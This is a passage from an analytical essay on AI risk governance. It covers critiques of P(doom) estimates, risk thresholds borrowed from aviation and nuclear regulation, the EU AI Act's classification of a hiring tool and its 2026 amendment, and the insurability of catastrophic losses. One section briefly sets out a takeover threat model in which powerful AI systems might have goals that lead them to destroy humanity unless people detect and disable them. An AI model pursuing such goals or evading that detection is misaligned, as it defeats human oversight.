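Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to what researchers count as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom influentially defined an existential risk as one that threatens either extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential for desirable development. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of peaceful, equal and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe under this definition. Someone who doesn't share Bostrom's hopes for technology might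 call that future a success. The definition also leaves open how much potential must be lost, so two analysts can't be sure they are estimating the same thing.

This is a serious problem for estimates of "existential catastrophe", such as the one in the adversarial collaboration. It affects the 2026 panel much less, because the panellists estimated deaths. Cremer and Kemp themselves recommend studying the chance of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

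Schuster and Woods (2021), in *Calamity Theory*, trace this style of reasoning partly to the probability theory used in insurance. They draw on Foucault and object that writers on existential risk treat humanity in the abstract. In a chapter on existential philosophy, *Calamity Theory* argues that reducing such risk makes sense only in concrete situations of suffering, such as those caused by racism or colonialism. An expected toll of 32 million does leave out who would be hurt first and who would be protected. But limiting risk reduction to those situations goes too far, since people may reasonably want to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone. The comparison with insurance also needs qualifying, because P(doom) uses the insurer's arithmetic but lacks the records of past losses that insurers rely on.

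### The case for using them

Narayanan and Kapoor accept in principle Ramsey and Savage's view that a person can assign a probability to any event. The dispute is about whether governments should act on such probabilities.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that there is often no alternative to probability estimates. Probabilities in risk management are commonly imprecise and contested, and somebody has to extract them from experts' qualitative opinions. Like Beck, he treats doing nothing as a choice.

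Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100 launches. Nobody had a large number of past launches from which to calculate the rate. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times and two were lost, so the engineers' estimate was far closer than the official figure. But the engineers knew the shuttle's parts, whereas nobody has yet built the superintelligent AI that most worries Hubinger.

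Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne try to show where a number comes from. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways humanity might survive:

- scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the necessary research;
- powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us;
- people reliably detect and disable the systems that do.

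Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

A pessimist who gives each of the four safeguards a 10% chance of working gets a probability of catastrophe of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues think such optimism is unreasonable and defend a figure of at least 5%. They point out that to get below 5%, even someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must be more than 75% confident that at least one of the remaining two safeguards will work, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

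This partly meets the demand for an explanation, since a critic can now dispute a particular step. But each input is still a judgement, and the result depends on how many steps there are. A fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working would halve 6.25% to about 3%. The argument also covers several thousand years, and its definition of destruction includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, so its 5% doesn't support Hubinger's estimate for the next decade.

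The two sides differ most over the burden of proof. Price puts it on those who dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it could kill billions of people. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict AI, because restrictions take away freedom and may be costly. No survey can settle which of these mistakes a government should try harder to avoid.

### What a track record can show

Superforecasters have done well in contests that reward accuracy, which is a reason to listen to them on elections and wars. Their record is much weaker evidence that they are right about extinction, because someone can be good at ordinary questions and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand about very rare events.

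AI as Normal Technology illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other also knows it but says 1% whenever it is lower, even if it is one in a million. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score higher under a common scoring rule. Under another rule it would take about a trillion.

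Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty when they conclude that nobody can detect such exaggeration. If an examiner chose 1,000 rare events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about five would happen, while the second forecaster would have predicted ten. Her error would begin to show after those 1,000 questions instead of a hundred million. Even so, skill at judging rare accidents might not carry over to superintelligent AI.

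The 2026 panel's short-range questions will provide a more relevant record. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American export ban on Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed, but it didn't count because the models were already public. If the panel is right on many such questions, readers will have reason to trust its forecasts about AI policy, and perhaps about smaller AI disasters. Nobody can build a good record by forecasting extinction, because nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast.

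### Numbers that bind designers

Aviation and nuclear regulators use very small probabilities to govern people who build things. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

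Suppose that an aircraft can't land without a certain computer, which fails once in 100,000 flight-hours. The American target is one such failure in a billion flight-hours, so the design misses it by a factor of 10,000. If the designer adds a second computer that fails independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, and the design passes. The target has changed the aircraft's design, whether or not it made anybody think flying was dangerous.

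Engineers check this by testing the parts and calculating the rest rather than by watching an aircraft for a billion hours, so these figures also go beyond any direct record. But a manufacturer can run a computer until it fails, whereas there is no comparable way to test the steps that might lead from an AI model to human extinction.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude benchmark for AI. He assumes about three serious accidents a year among 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one in 10 million flights, and would accept no higher risk from a technology that could end the species. It isn't obvious what in AI would correspond to a flight. If each model release counts as one, 100 releases could carry a total risk of about 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times what the benchmark would allow if the whole development of AI counted as a single flight.

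Koessler and colleagues propose a more practical kind of limit. A regulator might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They admit that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and that a limit would give companies a reason to produce low ones. They therefore recommend that companies use such limits to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then base most decisions on tests of those capabilities. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits.

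No regulator or major developer is publicly known to have adopted a numerical limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

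In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that developers still mostly expressed acceptable risk through capability thresholds. The numbers in California's law and the AI Act don't limit the probability of a disaster either.

Many companies instead assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that they choose different baselines. If the baseline is whatever rivals have already released, total risk can grow without any company breaking its own rule. Fifty models that each add 0.01 percentage points would together add half a percentage point.

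Saeri and colleagues write that many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The comparison is fair as a warning, but a nuclear regulator applies its limit to a particular plant whose operator has to answer for the result. The Delphi figures are averages of experts' beliefs about a whole technology, and no company has to change a model because those averages rise.

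### Pricing, limiting and persuading

People can use a probability to price a loss, set a limit or persuade. An actuary who changes a probability used for pricing changes a premium, and a regulator who changes one used as a limit changes what a designer may build. A probability used to persuade has an effect only if somebody finds it alarming or reassuring.

P(doom) belongs almost entirely to the third kind, and even there its effect is hard to isolate. After Hubinger gave his estimate of 10%, the British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence. According to City AM, Jones wrote that some people were talking about the end of humanity and others about marketing hype, and that "Either way, governments must now step in". He wanted the treaty whether the danger was real or exaggerated, so his conclusion would have been the same if the estimate had been 1%.

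The same percentage can also reassure one person and frighten another. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times smaller.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that stories about AI risk narrow the policies that governments consider. This may be true, but its evidence is three manifestos, which show what their writers hoped to achieve rather than what officials decided.

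An estimate can usefully be called a technique of rule if a different number would have led to a different decision. This test is more useful than Foucault's definition of government, which is so broad that a governmentality writer could count a persuasive estimate, a sermon or an advertisement as a technique of rule. On the available evidence, the aviation target clearly passes the test and P(doom) doesn't yet.

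Evidence that would change this judgement includes a licence condition that caps the probability of a catastrophe, a government cost-benefit analysis in which a measure passes at a probability of 3% and fails at 0.4%, or minutes showing that a company's leaders delayed a model because an estimate exceeded their limit. Researchers could also test whether the numbers persuade officials by giving similar groups the same account of the danger with 0.4%, 3% or no number at all. If all the groups chose the same policies, any influence would be coming from the account rather than the number.

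## Is the EU AI Act government through risk?

A risk category in the EU's AI Act changes what a company has to do, whereas a P(doom) of 10% has not yet changed what any developer may build. Software that ranks job applicants counts as "high-risk", so its maker will have to test it, document it and declare that it complies before selling it in Europe. The maker of a spam filter can ignore most of the Act. Article 3 uses the engineering definition of risk, the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but the legislators calculated neither when they put hiring software on the high-risk list. It is therefore unclear whether the Act governs through risk in Ewald and Dean's sense, by putting events into calculable form, or whether the legislators used "risk" to mean anything that worried them.

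### The categories

Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, count five tiers. The table below splits the high-risk tier in two, because its parts now take effect on different dates.

| Category | Example | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Reading employees' emotions at work | Nobody may sell or use the system | February 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Ranking job applicants | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, a conformity check | 2 December 2027 |
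| High-risk parts of regulated products | A safety component in a lift | Much the same, within the product's own safety checks | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency cases | A customer-service chatbot | Tell people that they are talking to a machine | August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The model behind the chatbot | Documentation, copyright compliance, a summary of the training content | August 2025 |
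| Everything else | A spam filter | Hardly any | – |

The bans also cover social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, the untargeted collection of face images to build recognition databases, and crime prediction based solely on profiling. Some bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live facial recognition in public places to look for victims, prevent a specific and imminent threat, or find people suspected of certain serious crimes, if a court or an independent authority approves it beforehand.

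The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. One covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as lifts and medical devices. The other covers uses listed under eight areas in Annex III of the Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The Commission can add uses within these areas but can't add new areas.

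A general-purpose model has no single use that legislators could put on a list, so they set separate duties for its providers. These duties are stricter if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than a certain amount of computation. Even companies that make or use unlisted systems must support their staff's knowledge of AI, though since July 2026 they don't have to bring anyone to a particular level.

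### A hiring tool from classification to CE mark

Suppose a Dutch company sells software that reads CVs, scores each applicant and shows recruiters the best five. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* gives the company a checklist. The company first has to decide whether the software is an AI system and identify its intended purpose, meaning the use described in the company's own documentation. Because the tool isn't part of a product such as a lift or a toy, the company then turns to Annex III, where the employment area covers software for recruiting or selecting people. In its worked examples, the Commission classifies a nearly identical tool as high-risk because recruiters rely mainly on its rankings, even though they may overrule them.

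According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for somebody else's assessment. Software that schedules interviews is exempt, and so is software that checks a lawyer's membership number against an official register. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* also reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change a system's classification.

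Classifying the tool does not require knowing how often it makes mistakes. The company starts estimating risk only after classification, under Article 9. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the copy published by the German firm DATUREX, Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

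For example, the company might run the tool on 2,000 old applications and find that it shortlists 120 of 1,000 men and 102 of 1,000 women. The impact ratio for women is

0.102 / 0.120 = 0.85.

The tool passes if the company set a minimum of 0.8 and fails if it set 0.9. Article 9 requires the company to choose a threshold before the test but doesn't specify one. With numbers this small, the gap could also be due to chance. Unlike an employer under New York's law, which only has to publish its ratio, the company has to decide whether the result is good enough.

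The company must also use suitable training data, build in automatic logging, write instructions for employers, and make sure that people can oversee the tool and that it is accurate and secure. It must then complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets all these requirements. Under Article 43, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the company does this check itself. Among the Annex III systems, only certain biometric ones need a "notified body", an outside organisation authorised to certify products. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation and confirms that it developed the tool as documented. It then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and enters the tool in an EU database.

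A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The maximum for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7%, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

### The amendment of July 2026

The Dutch company was originally due to meet these requirements by 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and extended the deadline by sixteen months. It also gave makers of high-risk parts of regulated products an extra year.

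The recitals state that the technical standards, the official guidance and many of the national authorities were late, and that starting on time would have raised costs too much. The Commission itself was supposed to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but did not release a draft until May.

The missing standards matter because European product law relies on them. Legislators write general requirements, and private standardisation bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, fill in the details at the Commission's request. A company may interpret the law for itself, but if it follows an official "harmonised standard", the authorities presume that it complies. For the hiring tool, a standard might specify how to measure unfair treatment and set a limit on it. Without one, the company would have to defend its own choice of 0.8 or 0.9.

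The amendment relaxed the rules in other ways. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't count unless its failure would endanger someone. It also moved machinery from the Act's main regime to the existing law on machines, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by 2 August 2028.

It also clarified the exemption for systems already on sale. A ranking tool first sold in November 2027 can stay on the market without meeting the high-risk requirements, while an identical tool first sold in January 2028 must meet them. A significant design change ends the exemption, so it may not last long for hiring tools, because software companies change their products often. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

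The legislators became stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by trying to make such material with a system.

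### Categories without a technique

The legislators kept the high-risk category but postponed its requirements. Miller and Rose's distinction between a programme of government and the technologies meant to achieve it fits this situation well. Parliament could vote to classify hiring software as high-risk, but it still needed a test of whether a ranking tool treats women fairly enough, which no vote could produce. Until somebody writes that test, officials know from the category which systems to worry about but have little guidance on what to do with them.

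The new bans took effect little more than four months after the amendment, without waiting for a standard. Foucault would have called this law rather than security, though the bans mix the two. According to the recitals, a provider's safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A company accused of breaking the ban may therefore argue about how often its filter fails.

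The delay is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim, common to most governmentality studies, that what authorities can do depends on the techniques available. The legislators set fixed dates, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. They also postponed requirements that hardly depend on a standard, such as keeping logs and giving employers instructions. The missing standards may explain why companies couldn't yet prove that their tools were fair, but the wish to save companies money better explains why they don't yet have to keep logs.

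### What speaks for the governmentality reading

Before the Act, exam-grading, credit-scoring and applicant-ranking programs were different products sold to different customers. Annex III puts them in a single class, which officials can count in a database and supervise under one set of rules. An official can sort these systems without meeting anyone they affect, as with the files on families that Castel described.

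Article 9 then turns a worry about unfairness into a metric with a threshold. The amendment makes such metrics easier to calculate. A company can't calculate an impact ratio for ethnic groups unless it knows, or can infer, the applicants' ethnicity, which European data law normally stops it from processing. The Act already had a narrow exception that let makers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends the exception, under strict conditions, to companies that use these systems and to other AI systems and models, but it doesn't require them to look for bias. The rule lets companies turn unfair treatment into a risk in Ewald's sense.

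The Act also leaves much of the governing to companies. Smuha and Yeung call this "meta-regulation", which is close to the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Crum defend. Smuha and Yeung ask whether a provider should decide which risks are acceptable, when the people who would suffer from them might decide differently. A rejected applicant, for example, might want a ratio of 0.95. They also find Article 9 ambiguous about risks that a provider can't reduce through design or better instructions. It could mean that the provider may ignore these risks, or that it may not sell the system if they are unacceptable.

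They expect self-assessment to work badly, and cite a comparison of toy recalls over two years. Recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where most manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. But recalls also depend on how hard the authorities look for unsafe toys. Outside certification has failed too. About 40,000 women in France received breast implants filled with industrial silicone, although a German certifier had approved the manufacturer. The certifier had audited the company's quality system but was not required to inspect the implants, an example of what Power calls the control of control.

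Since Smuha and Yeung wrote, the amendment has strengthened public supervision of the largest companies. The AI Office now generally supervises systems that a corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, demand access to a system and impose fines. If OpenAI sold a ranking tool built on its own model, it would usually answer to the AI Office, while the Dutch company would answer to its national authority even if its tool used the same model. The national authority can investigate only if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk. It can then act even if the tool meets every requirement, so the provider's judgement of what is acceptable isn't final.

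Galan and Schmidt, in *Risky Applications*, apply Foucault's historical method to the Act as the Commission first proposed it. They study risk as a "form of knowledge, style of thought, and technique", and find continuity with the EU's rules on product safety. The final text's CE mark, harmonised standards and self-assessment support this finding, as does the amendment returning machinery to its own law. A lawyer could tell the same history without Foucault, because the EU has regulated products this way since 1985 and its officials reused what they knew. But the history does help explain one of the difficulties with the Act, that it applies rules designed for toys and lifts to decisions about people.

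### What speaks against it

Combining the probability of harm with its severity would rank some AI systems differently from the way the Act does. Suppose two tools for ranking applicants each wrongly reject 1% of them. One handles 500 applicants a year and wrongly rejects 5, while the other handles 2 million and wrongly rejects 20,000. The Act treats both as high-risk and imposes essentially the same requirements on them. Now suppose a general chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one in 100,000 of its 50 million users each year, endangering 500 people. If its maker doesn't market it for medical use, the only requirement on the chatbot itself may be to disclose that it is a machine, though separate duties apply to the model behind it.

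The Act's list of high-risk uses came more from politics than from measurement. When the Commission proposed the Act, it acknowledged that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations. The legal scholars Grozdanovski and De Cooman concluded that the regulators had shown little interest in statistics on how systems cause harm. Parliament and the member states later added more uses with little explanation. Any use the Commission adds now must be at least as risky as those already listed, but the Act gives no method for comparing, say, an exam-grading program with one that assesses asylum claims. Some lawyers therefore argue that important parts of the Act are not risk-based.

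They are right about how the list was made, but legislators who waited for reliable rates might have had to wait until the harm had occurred, as happened with CFCs. The list resembles precaution in this respect, but it is much more permissive, because the Dutch company may sell its tool as soon as the company itself has approved it.

Fundamental rights create a deeper problem. If 10,000 women apply for jobs and the tool rejects 100 of them because of their sex, the rate is 1%, which an insurer could use. A judge hearing the case of one of those 100 women has no reason to consider that the other 9,900 were treated properly. Smuha and Yeung doubt that any standard can measure such violations, because whether someone's rights have been infringed depends on the circumstances and the reasons for the treatment. Yet CENELEC's rules call for "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods",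 and most people who write standards are engineers.

This objection goes slightly too far. Courts accept some interference with rights if it is proportionate, so interference doesn't always violate a right. A rate can also reveal discrimination that no single applicant could prove, because each of them sees only her own rejection. A ratio of 0.85 is a good reason to investigate the tool, but it can't show that the tool treated the women it rejected lawfully.

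Little of this resembles insurance as Ewald describes it. The Act creates no pool or premium. A wrongly rejected applicant can complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of the decision, but the Act gives her no right to damages. A French worker injured after 1898 was in roughly the opposite position, entitled to compensation but not to an explanation. If the Act governs through risk, it does so in Dean's broader sense, which includes techniques that don't compensate anyone.

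### Three other explanations

Regine Paul (2023) argues in *European Artificial Intelligence “trusted throughout the world”* that the Commission used risk to build a common European market for AI. AI was vague and unsettled, and dividing it into forbidden, controlled and free uses made it look like something one could regulate and sell. By banning some uses and promising tight control of others, the Commission could present European AI as a trustworthy brand. Paul bases this argument on documents and expert interviews, and finds that neither rational problem-solving nor a wish to appear legitimate fully explains why the Commission favoured regulating AI by risk.

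Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), treats risk regulation as one of several legal tools, and one that brings "policy baggage" from the fields where it developed. Regulators who choose it usually assume that people will adopt the technology, and try to fix its problems rather than ask whether anyone should use it. They deal poorly with harms that are hard to quantify, may present a political choice as a technical one, and rarely compensate people who are injured. Kaminski distinguishes four models of risk regulation, ranging from the heavily quantitative risk assessment of American agencies to risk management inside a company, which Article 9 of the AI Act most resembles.

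The simplest explanation of the Act is the EU's own, that duties should rise with the harm a system could do. This explanation needs no theory of government or markets, and the Act mostly follows it. For example, the Act treats a spam filter more leniently than a tool that decides who gets an interview.

| Account | What it predicts | What bears it out | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governmentality | Categories that make AI countable; companies that measure their own risks | The database, the thresholds in Article 9, the permission to count by ethnicity | Legislators drew up the list without calculating |
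| Paul | Rules that build a market and a brand | The CE mark, common rules for all member states, a delay to save costs | Little, because strict and lenient rules can both serve a market |
| Kaminski | Repair instead of refusal, trouble with rights, no compensation | Self-assessment, political choices left to standards bodies, no damages | Outright bans, which the amendment extended |
| Duties rise with harm | Stricter rules for worse harms, and changes when evidence changes | Higher fines for prohibited practices, exemptions for minor tasks | Duties that ignore a tool's scale and depend on when it was first sold |

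The Act excludes military systems, although weapons can do more harm than hiring software. National security belongs to the member states, so the exclusion reflects the limits of the EU's powers more than its view of the danger, and it adds little to the case against the plain explanation.

The amendment gives a better test, because Paul and Kaminski both published before it. Kaminski's account predicts the difficulty with standards very well. The legislators left a political question, how much unfairness is acceptable, to technical committees, which did not answer it in time. Her account fits the new bans less well, because the EU itself decided that nobody should sell such systems without effective safeguards. The plain explanation fits the bans best. "Nudification" apps were spreading, their victims were easy to identify, and the harm was serious.

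Paul's account best explains why the delay covered even the logs and the instructions. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces Article 1, which puts the internal market first among the Act's purposes. If the Commission mainly wanted a recognisable brand, it would have had reason to keep the categories and postpone the expense. The same evidence would fit a government that gave in to industry complaints, so it doesn't establish that the Commission originally wanted risk categories for this purpose.

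Paul's account also conflicts less with the governmentality reading than the plain explanation does. She explains why officials wanted to divide AI by risk, and the governmentality writers explain what the division lets those officials do. The plain explanation, by contrast, treats the harm as given and the categories as a response to it. On the evidence so far, the plain explanation accounts better for which systems are on the list, though only roughly, and the governmentality reading accounts better for what the makers of those systems then have to do.

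The standards may change that balance. If CEN and CENELEC required a ratio of at least 0.9 for ranking tools, the Dutch company would have to redesign a tool that scores 0.85, and the required ratio would govern what it may sell. If the standards only required the company to choose a metric and record its reasons, it could keep both the tool and its own threshold of 0.8.

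## When catastrophic losses can and cannot be insured

The AI Act requires companies to reduce certain risks but gives no right to damages to the people those companies harm. Insurance pays for harm, but Beck thought it would fail for the worst modern dangers. He took a private insurer's refusal to cover a danger as the sign that it had become too great for insurance. Insurers now have enough experience with nuclear accidents, terrorism and pandemics to test his claim.

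### Nine criteria

Insurance researchers still use a checklist for judging whether a risk can be insured that Baruch Berliner, who worked for the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (Biener and Eling, 2012) lists its nine criteria, of which five are actuarial, two concern the market and two concern society.

| Criterion | What it requires | What it protects against |
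|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses are accidental and independent, and their probability can be estimated | Claims that arrive together; a premium based on the wrong rate |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could pay for the worst single event | Bankruptcy from one event |
| Average loss | A typical event costs a moderate amount | A few large claims deciding the whole year's result |
| Loss exposure | There are enough cases | Too few cases to average out or to learn from |
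| Information | The customer doesn't know much more than the insurer | Mostly bad risks buying cover; insured customers becoming careless |
| Premium | It covers the insurer's costs, and customers can afford it | An insurer that loses money, or a policy nobody buys |
| Cover limits | Customers accept the maximum payment | A policy that pays too little to be useful |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Rewards for crime |
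| Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover and is reasonably stable | Banned policies; rules that change after the insurer has set its price |

Berliner's version of the fourth criterion required losses to be frequent. Biener and Eling instead require many policyholders, because settling frequent small claims can cost more than the cover is worth.

Different insurance markets fail to meet different criteria for insurability. Biener and Eling reviewed 131 studies of insurance for poor households, mostly in Africa and Asia. Information problems came up in 41% of the studies and problems with the premium in 38%, but problems with the maximum possible loss came up in only 5%. Catastrophes are usually hard to insure mainly because the losses are not independent and the maximum possible loss is too large.

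Schanz, Eling and colleagues (2020) write in *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk* that a risk that fails even one criterion is uninsurable for an insurer, but also that a risk is insurable if an insurer and a customer agree on cover and a price. These statements are consistent only if each insurer judges the criteria for itself, according to its capital and appetite for risk. They quote Berliner as saying that limits to insurability "cannot be defined, but only analysed", which suggests that he thought so too.

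### What correlation does to a pool

The pool of workers that illustrated Ewald's account was steady because one worker's accident didn't make another's more likely. Suppose an insurer has n equal policies. The claims on each have a variance of s² (the square of the standard deviation), and any two policies have a correlation of r, which is 0 if their claims are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The variance of the total is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) terms of r·s², one for each ordered pair of policies. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss:

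[n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = s²[(1 − r)/n + r].

The part divided by n shrinks as the insurer sells more policies. The other part doesn't, so the variance never falls below r·s².

The earlier pool of workers has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a 10,000-unit claim, so the expected loss is 100 units per policy. If claims are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is about 10 units. If the correlation between claims is only 0.01, it is about 100 units, and selling another 990,000 policies would reduce it only to 99.5.

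If claims are independent, about 1.3 million units will cover them in all but one year in a thousand. If a single cause, like the explosion in the earlier example, has the same 1% chance of striking everyone at once, the insurer needs 100 million units, although the expected loss is still one million a year.

The extra capital has to come from investors, who want a return for risking it. If they ask for 5% a year, the insurer with independent claims must add about 1.5 units to each premium of 100, while the insurer with correlated claims must add nearly 500. The second insurer's customers would then pay about six times their expected loss, and many would go without cover. A correlated loss can therefore fail Berliner's premium criterion even when everyone agrees on its probability.

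Knowing the correlation r isn't enough to set the capital. If the accident rate switches at random between 0 and 2% from year to year, the correlation is about 0.01 and the insurer needs about 2.4 million units. The correlation is the same if accidents are independent except that once in 10,000 years a single cause strikes everyone. An insurer with 1.3 million units would then still meet the one-in-a-thousand standard, but it would be ruined when that cause struck. After the attacks of September 2001, the industry's research body warned that insurers had to consider the possible maximum loss as well as the probable one, according to World Insurance Report's *The limits of insurability*.

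Such a cause may not appear in historical records. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, examined 994 losses from computer failures, attacks and misuse up to 2009, and found that only 16.8% were connected with a loss at another firm. That figure may understate the risk, because many firms run similar systems with the same weaknesses. Biener and colleagues also cite research showing that past incidents had been either widespread or prolonged, but never both, so the worst year may not have happened yet.

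Insurers can limit the effect of correlated losses by diversifying the risks they hold. Berliner points out in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (1984) that a new policy helps if it reduces the spread of the insurer's results relative to its premium income, even if it isn't independent of the old policies. In an example from Cutler and Zeckhauser's *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms* (1999), an insurer in California exchanges some of its earthquake risk for some of a Florida insurer's hurricane risk. This helps because an earthquake that may damage every house the California insurer covers doesn't cause hurricanes in Florida.

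### Nuclear accidents and the Price-Anderson Act

Since 1957 the United States has dealt with nuclear accidents through the Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor owners arrange cover for harm to the public and limits what they can owe. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. Each plant site must have as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this layer is worth

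95 × $158 million ≈ $15 billion.

A 5% surcharge brings the two layers to about $16.3 billion, which is the cap on the industry's liability. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for losses above the cap, and the act doesn't specify where that money would come from. In exchange for the cap, owners accept all liability for damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences.

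Reactor owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident happens. They then owe at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years.

Private insurers have priced the first layer of coverage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average premium of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. If insurers had no costs and took no profit, that premium would cover one full loss of $500 million about every 450 years. No American accident has exhausted the first layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area.

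By Beck's test, this is mostly a failure of private insurance. Insurers risk their own capital for only 3% of the $16.3 billion, and ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents. The 2011 Fukushima accident, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts the limit for a similar American accident at $47.8 billion, because the second layer would apply to each reactor separately. But Beck's term "uninsured" doesn't quite fit, since reactor owners have agreed to cover each other for far more than any insurer would.

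Critics call the cap a subsidy, while supporters reply that victims would get their money faster and more reliably than through ordinary lawsuits. Both may be right, but estimating the size of the subsidy requires knowing the probability of an accident. Suppose an accident at one reactor could cause $100 billion of damage, about $84 billion above the cap. If the yearly chance of such an accident is one in a million, the owner avoids an expected cost of $84,000 a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the owner avoids $8.4 million a year, more than seven times the insurance premium.

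### Terrorism after September 2001

Before the attacks of September 2001, a standard American commercial policy covered terrorism (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). Insurers had sold policies against all perils for seven decades. *Terrorism Losses and All* (2012) gives a behavioural explanation for both this practice and the exclusions that insurers introduced after the attacks.

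Cutler and Zeckhauser report that something similar had already happened in Britain, where insurers and reinsurers stopped covering terrorism damage immediately after bombings in London in 1992. They argue that insurers withdraw from a risk instead of raising the price because regulators may not allow the increase, or because insurers dislike open-ended losses so much that the price they would want is prohibitive. Tax and accounting rules can also make it expensive for an insurer to build up a large reserve over many quiet years.

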